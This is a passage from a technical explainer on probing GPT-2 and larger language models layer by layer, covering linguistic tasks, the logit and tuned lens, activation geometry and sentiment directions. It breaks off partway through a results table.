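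A depth profile alone doesn't show which sublayer caused a rise, but probing between the two sublayers, at $x_k + a_k$, shows whether the score rises at the attention or at the MLP. The division of labour between them isn't strict, since attention weights are themselves a nonlinear function of the vectors. Training an MLP probe alongside the linear one also helps. If the MLP probe does well where the linear probe fails, the information has probably already arrived, and later blocks can raise the linear score just by changing how that information is encoded.

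### Five linguistic tasks on GPT-2 small

The experiments in *Probing via Prompting* compare trained and random weights on five tasks. The researchers took them from OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of texts with linguistic labels, and used 116,000 examples for training and 12,000 for testing. The sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand" illustrates all five:

- **Part of speech:** "brand" is a noun.
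- **Constituents:** "is a global brand" is a verb phrase.
- **Named entities:** "Disney" is an organisation.
- **Semantic roles:** "The important thing about Disney" fills a particular role in relation to the verb "is".
- **Coreference:** "Disney" and "it" refer to the same thing.

Two of the three methods are ordinary probes, an MLP and a logistic regression. The third uses GPT-2 itself as the classifier. This method repeats the word or phrase in question after the sentence, and the model has to produce a label symbol as the next token. The model's weights stay frozen, but a trained prefix, a set of extra vectors that the attention heads can attend to, steers the model towards the task.

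| Accuracy in %, trained / random weights | MLP probe | Logistic regression | Prompting | Always the most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.0 / 47.9 | 89.6 / 38.8 | 94.3 / 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Constituents | 82.1 / 45.2 | 71.3 / 42.7 | 86.7 / 36.0 | 35.7 |
| Named entities | 88.4 / 35.9 | 87.8 / 29.8 | 93.8 / 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Semantic roles | 84.1 / 53.1 | 77.4 / 48.0 | 85.5 / 33.4 | 33.4 |
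| Coreference | 87.1 / 78.3 | 81.2 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 78.3 | 78.3 |

The MLP probe for part of speech reached 94.01% accuracy when the model had trained weights and 47.89% when it had random ones. Even the score with random weights is far above the 12.58% from always guessing the most frequent tag, because random vectors still let a probe recognise many words and learn their tags. Training the embeddings and the blocks accounts for the other 46 points.

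The 87% on coreference is weaker than it looks, because always guessing the more common answer ("true" or "false") already gives 78%. The logistic regression adds less than 3 points to that 78%.

The MLP probe reads a learned weighted mix of points 1 to 12, while the logistic regression reads only the last layer, so none of these accuracies measures a single middle layer. The MLP's 11-point lead on constituents may come from its hidden layer, its access to earlier points, or both.

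### One model, three orders

To locate each task in the model, the researchers used the centre of gravity, which the earlier BERT study by Tenney and colleagues had introduced:

$$\mathbb{E}_n[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} n(\ell)\, \ell .$$

Here $n(\ell)$ is the share of weight on layer $\ell$, and the shares add up to 1. For the MLP probe, the shares are the learned mixing weights. For the other two methods, the researchers removed attention heads during training until 96 of the 144 remained, and $n(\ell)$ is the share of the remaining heads that are in layer $\ell$.

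Tenney and colleagues had found that BERT encodes syntax in earlier layers than meaning, in the same order as the steps of a traditional language-processing system. With the MLP probe, GPT-2 small appeared to follow this order too, but the other methods disagreed:

| Method | Order from lowest to highest centre of gravity |
|---|---|
| MLP probe | part of speech, constituents, semantic roles, named entities, coreference |
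| Logistic regression | semantic roles, constituents and coreference all below part of speech; named entities above it |
| Prompting | semantic roles, coreference, constituents, named entities, part of speech |

In the same model, one method places part of speech first in the order and another places it last. The researchers conclude that nobody should base claims about such an order on a single method.

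Part of the disagreement probably arises because $n(\ell)$ measures different things. Mixing weights show which layers are useful to a probe. Surviving heads show which computations the task requires. With prompting, these include relating the repeated word to the sentence and producing the label. A concept can be readable in early layers even when producing the answer requires late heads.

The two scales also differ in range. Mixing weights can put the centre anywhere from 1 to 12. The 96 surviving heads, at most 12 per layer, must cover at least eight layers, so their centre must lie between 4.5 and 8.5, and small differences can change the order. The centre may also be a poor layer to probe. If a probe puts half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 10, the centre is layer 7, which the probe doesn't use.

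The researchers also deleted the 96 heads essential to each task to see how much the model's own predictions depend on them. The loss in next-word prediction, which is 3.42 for the intact model, rose to 6.94 when they deleted random heads and to between 7.04 (semantic roles) and 7.64 (named entities) when they deleted the essential ones. Part of speech had the highest probing accuracy but ranked only third by this measure. These differences are small compared with the damage from removing any two thirds of the heads. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), a broader study of 32 open-weight models, similarly found that the syntactic features probes extracted did not predict how well the models did on tests of syntax.

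### Accuracy at each layer

Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2023) scored each layer of GPT-2 in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, which compares language models with brain scans of people listening to a story. Their GPT-2 had 12 layers and 768 dimensions, which is the small model. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression on existing sentence datasets, then tested it on the words of the story.

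| Accuracy in % | Chance | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 42.8 | 54.1 | 52.9 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 50.4 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 7 |
| Top-level constituents | 53.6 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.4 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 6 |
| Tense of the main verb | 66.3 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 9 |
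| Number of the subject | 83.2 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 11 |
| Number of the object | 80.8 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 89.0 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 9 |

Oota and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which surface information is strongest in the early to middle layers, syntax in the middle, and semantics from the middle to the top. The best layers do fall roughly in that order, but the scores for five of the six properties vary by less than 3 points across layers. Only the score for subject number (singular or plural) changes much. It starts almost at chance in layer 1, gains 5 points by layer 4, and then rises slowly to its peak in layer 11.

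The curves may be flat for several reasons. The story has 8,267 words, and in every task except sentence length, each word carries the label of its whole sentence. At the start of a sentence, GPT-2 hasn't yet received the words that decide the label, which limits accuracy at every layer. Because words share labels, the test also contains far fewer independent cases than words, so a half-point lead is weak evidence about which layer is best. The sweep also starts after block 0, so the table would miss any jump between points 0 and 1.

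The semantic group is also debatable, because its members (tense, subject number and object number) are grammatical properties that English often marks on the word itself. Li and Subramani probed each word's own inflection and found a peak halfway through GPT-2 small. Here the probe has to recover the number of the main clause's subject from any word in the sentence, so that information first has to move from the subject to other words. The late peak may reflect that distance more than meaning.

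### How far attention reaches

GPT-2's attention patterns are more direct evidence of how information travels. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how often GPT-2 small's heads connect words that also have a grammatical link, such as a verb and its subject. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $\mathrm{dep}(i,j)$ is 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise, then a head's dependency alignment is

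$$\mathrm{DepAl} = \frac{\sum \alpha_{ij}\,\mathrm{dep}(i,j)}{\sum \alpha_{ij}} ,$$

summed over all pairs in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They left out attention to the first token, which took up 57% of the total and which they considered uninformative.

Alignment was highest in layers 2 to 4, counting from 0. Vig and Belinkov's abstract places it in "the middle layers", although all three are in the first half of the model. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020), a survey, lists the 4th and 5th layers as the strongest, which are layers 3 and 4 when counting from 0. A probe at about points 3 to 5 could read what the heads in layers 2 to 4 add.

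A head can have high alignment without analysing grammar. The best-aligned head in the model, head 11 in layer 4, scored 0.42, but it attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. In the same corpus, 42% of neighbouring token pairs are grammatically linked, so this head gets its score from distance alone. The share falls to 7% for tokens five apart and 2% for tokens ten apart. Across all heads, alignment decreased with average attention distance (a correlation of −0.73).

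Attention spanned the longest distances in the deepest layers. Vig and Belinkov also found that the five heads most focused on determiners, such as "the", were all in the first four layers, while the five most focused on proper nouns were all in the last three. These results fit a progression from nearby words to distant ones at least as well as a progression from syntax to meaning. But attention weights show only which tokens a head attends to, not what information it copies or whether a linear probe can read the result.

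### Grammar in GPT-2 XL

*Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer rise with depth in GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models. The researchers trained logistic regressions to distinguish grammatical sentences, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla", from nearly identical ungrammatical ones, such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", on 67 tasks with 1,000 pairs each. They set aside 26 tasks on which an average of context-free word vectors already scored above 0.9 on the F1 measure, so the other 41 are much less likely to depend on vocabulary alone.

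On these, scores rose gradually over the first third of the model's 48 layers and then declined slightly. Because the probe read each sentence's last token, much of the rise must come from attention gathering information there. For each task, the researchers also recorded the first layer at which the score reached 99% of its maximum:

| Type of task | Layers needed in GPT-2 XL | Relative depth | Same relative depth in GPT-2 small |
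|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | about 14 | 29% | between points 3 and 4 |
| Morphology (word forms) | about 16 | 33% | point 4 |
| Between semantics and syntax | about 20 | 42% | point 5 |

The last column is only a conversion, which the study did not test on the small model. GPT-2 XL has four times as many blocks, so it may complete the same number of steps at a smaller relative depth.

The traditional order puts word forms before syntax, but here they come after. The category's name is probably misleading, because it includes subject-verb agreement, which depends on a word elsewhere in the sentence. He et al. also found that tasks with more complex sentences, measured as syntax tree depth divided by sentence length, needed more layers (a correlation of 0.58). The amount of structure the model has to combine may therefore predict a concept's layer better than whether linguists classify it as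 syntax or semantics.

### Syntax and meaning in newer models

Most of the evidence on linguistic order described so far dates from before 2025, and the GPT-2 models it used are small by current standards. Two later studies refine these findings, one by applying a new method to BERT and the other by examining much larger models.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) looked for an order within syntax. It used Tenney and colleagues' expected layer, which weights each layer by how much the score improves there:

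$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bigl(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\bigr)\,\ell}{S(L) - S(0)} .$$

$S(\ell)$ is the score of a probe that can use all layers up to $\ell$. If $S(\ell)$ rises from 50% at the embedding to 80% at layer 3 and 90% at layer 9, and is flat in between, the expected layer is $(30 \times 3 + 10 \times 9)/40 = 4.5$. Unlike the centre of gravity, the expected layer excludes whatever the probe can already read from the embedding.

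In both sizes of BERT, the structure inside short phrases, such as the subject, had a lower expected layer than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. This supports the view that BERT represents local structure in earlier layers than the overall structure of the sentence. The paper focuses on BERT because GPT-2 processes a sentence from left to right, so the method can't track how GPT-2's analysis develops from word to word.

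Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) partly confirm in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* that syntax comes before meaning in much larger models. They studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 using about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, and a second set of paraphrase pairs. They measured whether sentences that were close neighbours in one half of the pairs had partners that were close neighbours in the other half, rather than training a probe at each layer. The measure is 0 for unrelated sentences and 1 for a perfect match.

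Sentences with the same syntax had a similarity above 0.7 in every layer when the vectors of their last few tokens were concatenated. Paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the middle ones. Meaning thus became prominent later than syntax but did not replace it. Much of the early syntactic similarity may come from the words themselves, since embeddings alone are enough to identify most parts of speech.

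Syntax and meaning were also partly separable. For each sentence, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same syntax and removed that direction from the sentence's vector. This lowered a linear probe's best accuracy in predicting the sequence of parts of speech from 85% to 10%, but slightly improved paraphrase matching. Removing a direction built from translations of the sentence left the probe's accuracy at 85% but lowered the share of correct paraphrases among the top three matches from 85% to 66%.

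The overall results also held in Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, though meaning was strongest at somewhat different depths. In Gemma the semantic phase came earlier, and a dip followed it. In DeepSeek-V3 the similarity between paraphrases stayed high almost to the end and dropped clearly only at the last layer.

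## Late layers and why accuracy often falls there

Probe accuracy often falls over the last few readout points. For example, the accuracy of Li and Subramani's linear probe for a word's base form kept falling until the end of GPT-2 small. The training goal can cause such a drop, because the late blocks turn each vector into a prediction of the next token and facts about the current word matter less. The geometry of the late vectors can also cause one. They are long, are dominated by a few coordinates and all point in similar directions, which can make some methods fail even when the concept is still there.

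### What the final vector is for

In "The film was great.", the vector for " film" begins as the embedding of that word. Up to point 11, the model uses the vector to predict the next token, and attention heads in the remaining blocks can copy information from it to later positions. There is no attention after block 11, so the final vector is used only to predict the next token, and training shapes that vector only to improve the scores for that token.

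GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, so training favors removing the current word from the final vector. If that vector still contained a large part of the embedding of " film", the score of " film" would rise, and the model would tend to continue "The film" with another "film". The blocks have to cancel or outweigh that part.

Late layers don't have to erase the word altogether, because information in directions that barely affect the scores does no harm. The residual stream has plenty of room for such information. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) estimates that the part the output step uses has fewer than 20 effective dimensions on constrained prompts, out of thousands in the models it examined. The training goal therefore explains why a concept may no longer be readable in a late layer, but it doesn't guarantee that the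 concept disappears.

### Predictions from unfinished vectors

The logit lens makes the shift towards the next token visible. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The method takes the vector at point $k$ and applies the model's final step to it at once, as if no blocks followed. If $E$ is the embedding table and $\mathrm{LN}_f$ the final normalisation, the lens gives the probabilities

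$$q_k = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(E\,\mathrm{LN}_f(x_k)\bigr) ,$$

while the model's actual output is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(E\,\mathrm{LN}_f\bigl(x_k + \textstyle\sum_{j=k}^{11}(a_j + m_j)\bigr)\Bigr) .$$

The lens simply leaves out what the later blocks would have added. At point 12 nothing is missing, and the two agree.

On GPT-2 XL, nostalgebraist found that the earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow predictions, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the prediction was often close to the final one. When the input was a sentence about GPT-3 cut off at "an aut", one layer ranked "oreceptor" first, and later layers replaced it with "oregressive".

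A common way to compare two such sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} ,$$

which is zero when they are identical. By this measure, the output of the very first block already looked more like the final prediction than like the input, and nostalgebraist concluded that the model discards the input almost immediately. An addendum to the post weakens this claim. Readers had pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance, and when nostalgebraist measured from the input instead, the jump was much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257.

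The post also gives an example of what the lens can miss. In a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the lens showed the correct prediction of the second "plasma" only in the last few layers. The model must have carried the word in a form that the lens did not pick up.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but often fails on the GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT models. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average probabilities for vocabulary items differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

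They identify two reasons. The later blocks' contributions may be far from zero on average, so leaving them out shifts every prediction in the same way. Layers may also represent the same feature differently. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_k$ and a learned vector $b_k$ at each layer:

$$\tilde q_k = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(E\,\mathrm{LN}_f(A_k x_k + b_k)\bigr) .$$

Training adjusts $A_k$ and $b_k$ to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde q_k)$, averaged over ordinary text, while the model stays frozen. In GPT-2 small, $A_k$ and $b_k$ together have about 590,000 parameters per layer. The target is the model's own output, so training needs no labels and does little to encourage learning anything the model itself does not predict.

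Neither lens replaces a concept probe, because a lens shows only which next token a vector already makes likely. Using a lens and a probe on the same layers can show whether the probe's score for a concept drops in the layers where the next-token prediction forms.

### Four proposed stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made this kind of comparison in 16 models, from GPT-2 small up to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They propose that a language model works in four stages:

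| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; deleting the first layer ruins the predictions |
| Feature engineering | builds features that depend on context | accuracy of a word-sense probe rises; lens predictions stay uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | turns features into candidate next tokens | lens predictions become more certain; "prediction neurons" appear |
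| Residual sharpening | removes unlikely candidates | "suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons; MLP outputs grow |

The word-sense probe used the vector of the word itself to predict whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". In every model, including GPT-2 small, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. The logit lens predictions remained uncertain up to about the same depth, then grew steadily more confident and closer to the final output.

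To find the neurons behind this change, Lad and colleagues multiplied each MLP neuron's output weights by the table that produces the final scores, which gives how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small set of tokens and hardly affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a small set. Prediction neurons began to appear near the midpoint and were most common at about 85% of the model's depth. Suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. In GPT-2 small, 85% of the depth is roughly point 10, and the last tenth of the model is little more than block 11. Both kinds are rare in the GPT-2 family. Their density is five to eight times lower than in the best Phi models, which have nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer.

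Models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions when layers were deleted or swapped, and changes to the middle layers did much less damage than changes to the first layer. Swapping the last two layers badly damaged some models but left the predictions of GPT-2 models largely unchanged. The order of the last two layers may therefore matter less in GPT-2 than the name "sharpening" suggests.

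*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, also changes near the middle. The size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream dropped sharply there and stayed small afterwards, except in the last few layers.

The four stages are averages. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are approximate, that stages can overlap within a layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Sentiment in GPT-2 may be an exception to the scheme. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, replaced activations with ones from other inputs and found that the model integrates negation and sarcasm mainly in layers 8 to 11. According to the four-stage account, the model should be turning finished features into predictions in those layers.

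A fall in probe accuracy alongside a rise in prediction accuracy doesn't prove that one causes the other. Late-layer vectors also differ in geometry from early ones, and that alone could lower some probe scores.

### Long vectors, large coordinates and a narrow cone

According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the length of the residual-stream vector grows by a factor of 4.3 over the layers it analysed in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.5 and 4.4 in two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. *Transforming Rank* (2026), which followed a single fixed prompt through GPT-2 small and medium, found most of the growth in the final blocks.

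A probe can lose accuracy when unrelated variation in the activations grows and the concept's signal doesn't. Longer activation vectors do no harm by themselves, since the probe can use smaller weights. Suppose an early block separates the averages of positive and negative examples by 1 unit along some direction, and other variation along that direction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. A threshold halfway between the averages then classifies 98% of examples correctly. If that variation grows by a factor of 4.3 while the gap stays at 1, accuracy drops to 68%. A probe can avoid this loss only if it finds another direction with less noise, or if later blocks strengthen the signal.

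The growth is also uneven across the 768 coordinates, and this shows up in cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} .$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, random pairs would average 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found an average of about 0.6 for randomly chosen words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2. The average then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12, which means the vectors there occupy a narrow cone.

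Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this crowding to a handful of coordinates. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from 128-token Wikipedia passages and measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine. They also computed the straight-line distance between the tokens in each pair, once with all coordinates and once without the three that vary most. The last column below gives the share of the variation in the full distances that the distances without those three explain.

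| Layer of GPT-2 | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of it from the top three coordinates | Distance variation explained without three coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.484 | 16% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0.626 | 64% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 0.549 | 72% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 0.461 | 67% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.498 | 79% | 2.2% |
| 11 | 0.640 | 81% | 97.4% |
| 12 | 0.885 | 97% | 33.3% |

The crowding eases between layers 1 and 8, then increases sharply in the last two layers. At layer 8, three of the 768 coordinates account for practically all the differences in distance.

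Much of that last effect probably comes from a single position. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's exceptionally large values occur only at the starting token, in a few fixed coordinates. About one random pair in 64 in the Wikipedia sample includes a first token, and the distance between the tokens in such a pair would be so large that it could dominate the statistics. This would also explain why removing one coordinate changed little, since the first token would still have very large values in the others. Researchers who average over all tokens or cluster them should therefore leave out the first position, but a probe applied to a later token avoids the problem.

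Whether GPT-2 relies on these coordinates is less clear. Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero in the last four layers and found that removing the dominant ones barely changed the model's predictions. *basic facts about language model internals*, a post by the research company Conjecture, traces the outlying coordinates through GPT-2 small and reports that removing them had a large effect on the model's loss. The two groups may have removed different coordinates at different depths. This question is secondary for probing, because a coordinate can affect the model's predictions and still be unrelated to the concept.

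The narrow cone itself is harmless to logistic regression. The average squared length of a set of vectors splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ is their average. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) shows that the share of the first part increases with depth. A large common vector $\mu$ makes all directions similar, but it adds the same number, $w \cdot \mu$, to every probe score, and the bias $b$ can absorb it. The second part still grows in absolute terms through GPT-2, except in the final layer. Within it, differences between occurrences of the same word take up a growing share, and differences between words a shrinking one. The training goal would lead one to expect this, since the same word can have very different continuations.

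### An example with two coordinates

A toy dataset has 20 examples, each with two coordinates. The first coordinate is either 0 or 100 and is almost unrelated to the concept. The second is 2 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones.

| | First coordinate 100 | First coordinate 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (second coordinate 2) | 6 examples | 4 examples |
| Negative (second coordinate 0) | 4 examples | 6 examples |

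Without using the labels, 2-means clustering searches for the two groups with the smallest total squared distance between the examples and their group's average. Dividing by the concept gives a total of 48,000, because each group still contains both 0s and 100s in the first coordinate. Dividing by the first coordinate gives 19.2. The method therefore divides by the first coordinate, which is irrelevant to the concept, and its groups match the labels for only 12 of the 20 examples.

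A difference-of-means direction also gets only 12 of 20 correct. The averages are (60, 2) and (40, 0), so $d = (20, 2)$, and the first coordinate determines every score. Logistic regression on the raw numbers can find the concept if the penalty is weak, but a very strong penalty keeps its weights close to the direction of $d$, so it makes the same mistakes.

Standardisation subtracts 50 from the first coordinate and divides by 50, and subtracts 1 from the second and divides by 1, so every value becomes −1 or 1. Logistic regression then puts most of its weight on the second coordinate and classifies all 20 examples correctly. The difference of means becomes (0.4, 2) and also succeeds. But 2-means still doesn't favour the concept, because splitting the examples by either coordinate now gives a total of 19.2, and only the labels show which coordinate matters.

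A drop in a clustering score at late layers is poor evidence that a concept has become unreadable. This applies to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), which clusters GPT-2's vectors by sentiment and finds that the score collapses at the last layer.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine similarities between word vectors with human ratings of how similar the words are. In GPT-2's last layer, similarities between the raw vectors matched the ratings poorly. After standardisation, the later layers did as well as the middle ones or better. Subtracting each coordinate's mean was not enough on its own in the last layer, because its dominant coordinates also have exceptionally high variance.

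They conclude that the vectors keep their quality in the late layers but that a few coordinates hide it. That conclusion holds for the vectors they compared, each an average over 200 to 500 sentences containing the word. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one context, so the result is weaker evidence about the vector from a single occurrence, which is what a probe usually reads.

### What the final normalisation changes

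The last row of the table needs separate treatment. Both studies of GPT-2's cosines used Hugging Face's library, whose final entry is normally point 12 after the model's last normalisation. Written out for one vector, that step is

$$\mathrm{LN}_f(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s(x)} + \beta .$$

Here $\bar x$ and $s(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's 768 numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.

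Dividing a vector by $s(x)$ does not change its direction, so the jump in average cosine from 0.640 to 0.885 must come from block 11 or from the other parts of this formula. $\gamma$ can enlarge a few coordinates and $\beta$ adds the same vector to every example, and either could narrow the cone. The normalisation may also be why the variance of GPT-2's vectors stops growing at the final layer, because the division brings every vector to the same length, about 27.7, before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ apply.

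For a linear probe, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are easy to accommodate, since they act identically on every example and other values of $w$ and $b$ make up for them. The division does more. Collect everything constant in the probe's score into one number $c$, and let $v$ be the weights after multiplication by $\gamma$. The probe predicts that the concept is present when

$$v \cdot (x - \bar{x}) > -c \, s(x) .$$

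In terms of the raw vector, the threshold now depends on the vector's length. If $c$ is zero, the division has no effect on the probe's decisions. Otherwise, it can help by removing differences in length that obscure a concept, or hurt by making a concept unreadable if it shows up only as a difference in length. Probing point 12 both before and after the normalisation separates this effect from that of block 11.

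### Telling the two causes apart

The simplest way to test whether large coordinates cause a late drop in accuracy is to standardise the activations. Without a penalty, logistic regression can undo any fixed rescaling of the coordinates, so large coordinates can affect it only through the penalty, a training run that stops too early or a shortage of examples. If the drop shrinks after standardisation, with the penalty chosen again at each point, the geometry of the activations caused at least part of it. If the drop remains, adding training examples shows whether overfitting explains it.

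If accuracy still drops after both checks, a linear probe can no longer read the concept well, as expected from the training goal for facts about the current word. An MLP probe can then show whether the information is still present in another form. Li and Subramani's results for base forms suggest that some of the information changes form and some becomes harder for either probe to extract.

### Task type as a counterexample

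Accuracy doesn't always fall in the late layers. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, an ICML workshop paper, Raja and Vats (2025) trained probes to tell whether a prompt's task was sentiment analysis, addition or a factual question. They wrote synthetic prompts, averaged the vectors of all tokens at each layer and fitted a logistic regression for each of ten random train-test splits.

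In GPT-2 small, accuracy rose steadily with depth. In GPT-2 medium, it climbed sharply in the second half and approached 90% in the final layers. Raja and Vats say accuracy peaks in the middle of distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with six blocks, but in their appendix they place the peak at "around layers 5–6", which is close to the end.

A rising curve makes sense for this concept because the type of task narrows down what can follow, so the final vector has to reflect it. For example, the next token is usually a number after an addition problem and a word such as "positive" after a request for a sentiment label.

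The experiment is weak evidence for that explanation, though. A probe can identify an addition prompt from its digits and plus signs, and an average over all tokens includes them from point 0 on. The study has no embedding baseline or random-label control, and the paper doesn't report how many prompts it used.

The accuracies are also surprisingly low for such an easy distinction. A separate test on the final layer gave 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for GPT-2 small and 73% for GPT-2 medium, while guessing among three equally common tasks would give 33%. The paper calls this a consistent improvement with scale, although GPT-2 small scored below the smaller distilgpt2. The 73% is hard to reconcile with the figure near 90% in the sweep.

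Averaging over tokens may have added another problem, because the average includes the first token, which has a few huge values that are nearly the same in every prompt. Averaging over $T$ tokens divides these values by $T$, so the averaged vector partly reflects the prompt's length. If the last blocks reduce these values, as the distances at layer 11 suggest, probing could become easier there for reasons unrelated to the concept. Leaving out the first token and standardising the averages would test this.

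### When to probe the last layer

The last layer is a reasonable choice if the concept concerns the model's next output. Lad and colleagues tested such a case in GPT-2 XL, using one token's activations to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Linear probes on small groups of prediction neurons sometimes did better than the model's own top prediction. Those neurons are most common late in the model, where a probe for the current word's meaning is already losing accuracy.

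Late layers also suit concepts that limit the next word, such as the number of the subject, which determines the form of a coming verb. The score for subject number peaked late in Oota and colleagues' sweep, though only by a small margin. The last layer is also a sensible place to start when software returns only the final vectors, provided the researcher standardises them and uses a labelled probe rather than clustering.

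The last layer will often do no better than a middle one when the concept is a property of the current word or of the text so far. In a comparison of ten larger models, the final layer was never the best. For these properties, the last layer is worth relying on only if it beats a middle layer on the same held-out examples.

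## Sentiment followed through every layer of GPT-2 small

Curt Tigges, Oskar Hollinsworth, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda looked for sentiment at every readout point of GPT-2 small in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They tested the result on three kinds of words, and a different layer worked best for each kind.

Their examples are short film reviews with a fixed template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb always express the same sentiment, such as "incredible" with "enjoyed" or "horrible" with "hated". The next word the model predicts shows whether it has detected the sentiment, since "great" fits a positive review and "terrible" a negative one. The researchers used 55 adjectives to find a sentiment direction at each point and kept another 30 for testing. They did not use the eight verbs to find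 directions.

### Five ways to find a direction

All five methods start from the vectors at the adjective. The difference of means and logistic regression need labels, but 2-means clustering does not. Its direction runs from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other. Principal component analysis (PCA) also works without labels. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, which is the unit vector $u$ that maximises

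$$\sum_i \bigl(u \cdot (x_i - \mu)\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector. Clustering and PCA can therefore find sentiment only if it is among the largest differences between the adjectives.

The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), relies on the model's output. Take the vector $x$ from one review, the vector $x'$ from a review with the opposite sentiment, and a unit vector $\theta$. Directional patching replaces $x$ with

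$$\tilde{x} = x + (\theta \cdot x' - \theta \cdot x)\,\theta ,$$

which swaps the component along $\theta$ and leaves everything else in $x$ unchanged. The model then continues its computation from $\tilde{x}$. DAS adjusts $\theta$ by gradient descent until this one swapped number has as much control as possible over whether the model prefers a positive or a negative next word.

The five directions are similar in GPT-2 small's first layer, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.73 (DAS and 2-means) to 0.99 (logistic regression and the difference of means). A random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. The close match between logistic regression and the difference of means suggests either that few coordinates at this depth vary enough within both classes to make the two directions differ, or that a strong penalty kept them similar.

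The early direction also works outside film reviews. Tigges and colleagues used it to score tokens from OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training text, and asked GPT-4 to judge the sentiment of those in the top and bottom 0.1%. GPT-4's labels matched the direction found by 2-means in 78% of cases and the one found by logistic regression in 89%, with the other methods in between. Tokens with middling scores were mostly neutral. The researchers made only a cursory check of GPT-4's judgements.

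### Three tests and three choices of layer

For the layer-by-layer comparison, the researchers fitted 2-means to the training adjectives at each point and used the two clusters to classify new words. The adverbs appeared in a different template, "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very". The table shows accuracy at eight of the thirteen points.

| Readout point | Adverbs in the new template | Verbs | Held-out adjectives |
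|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
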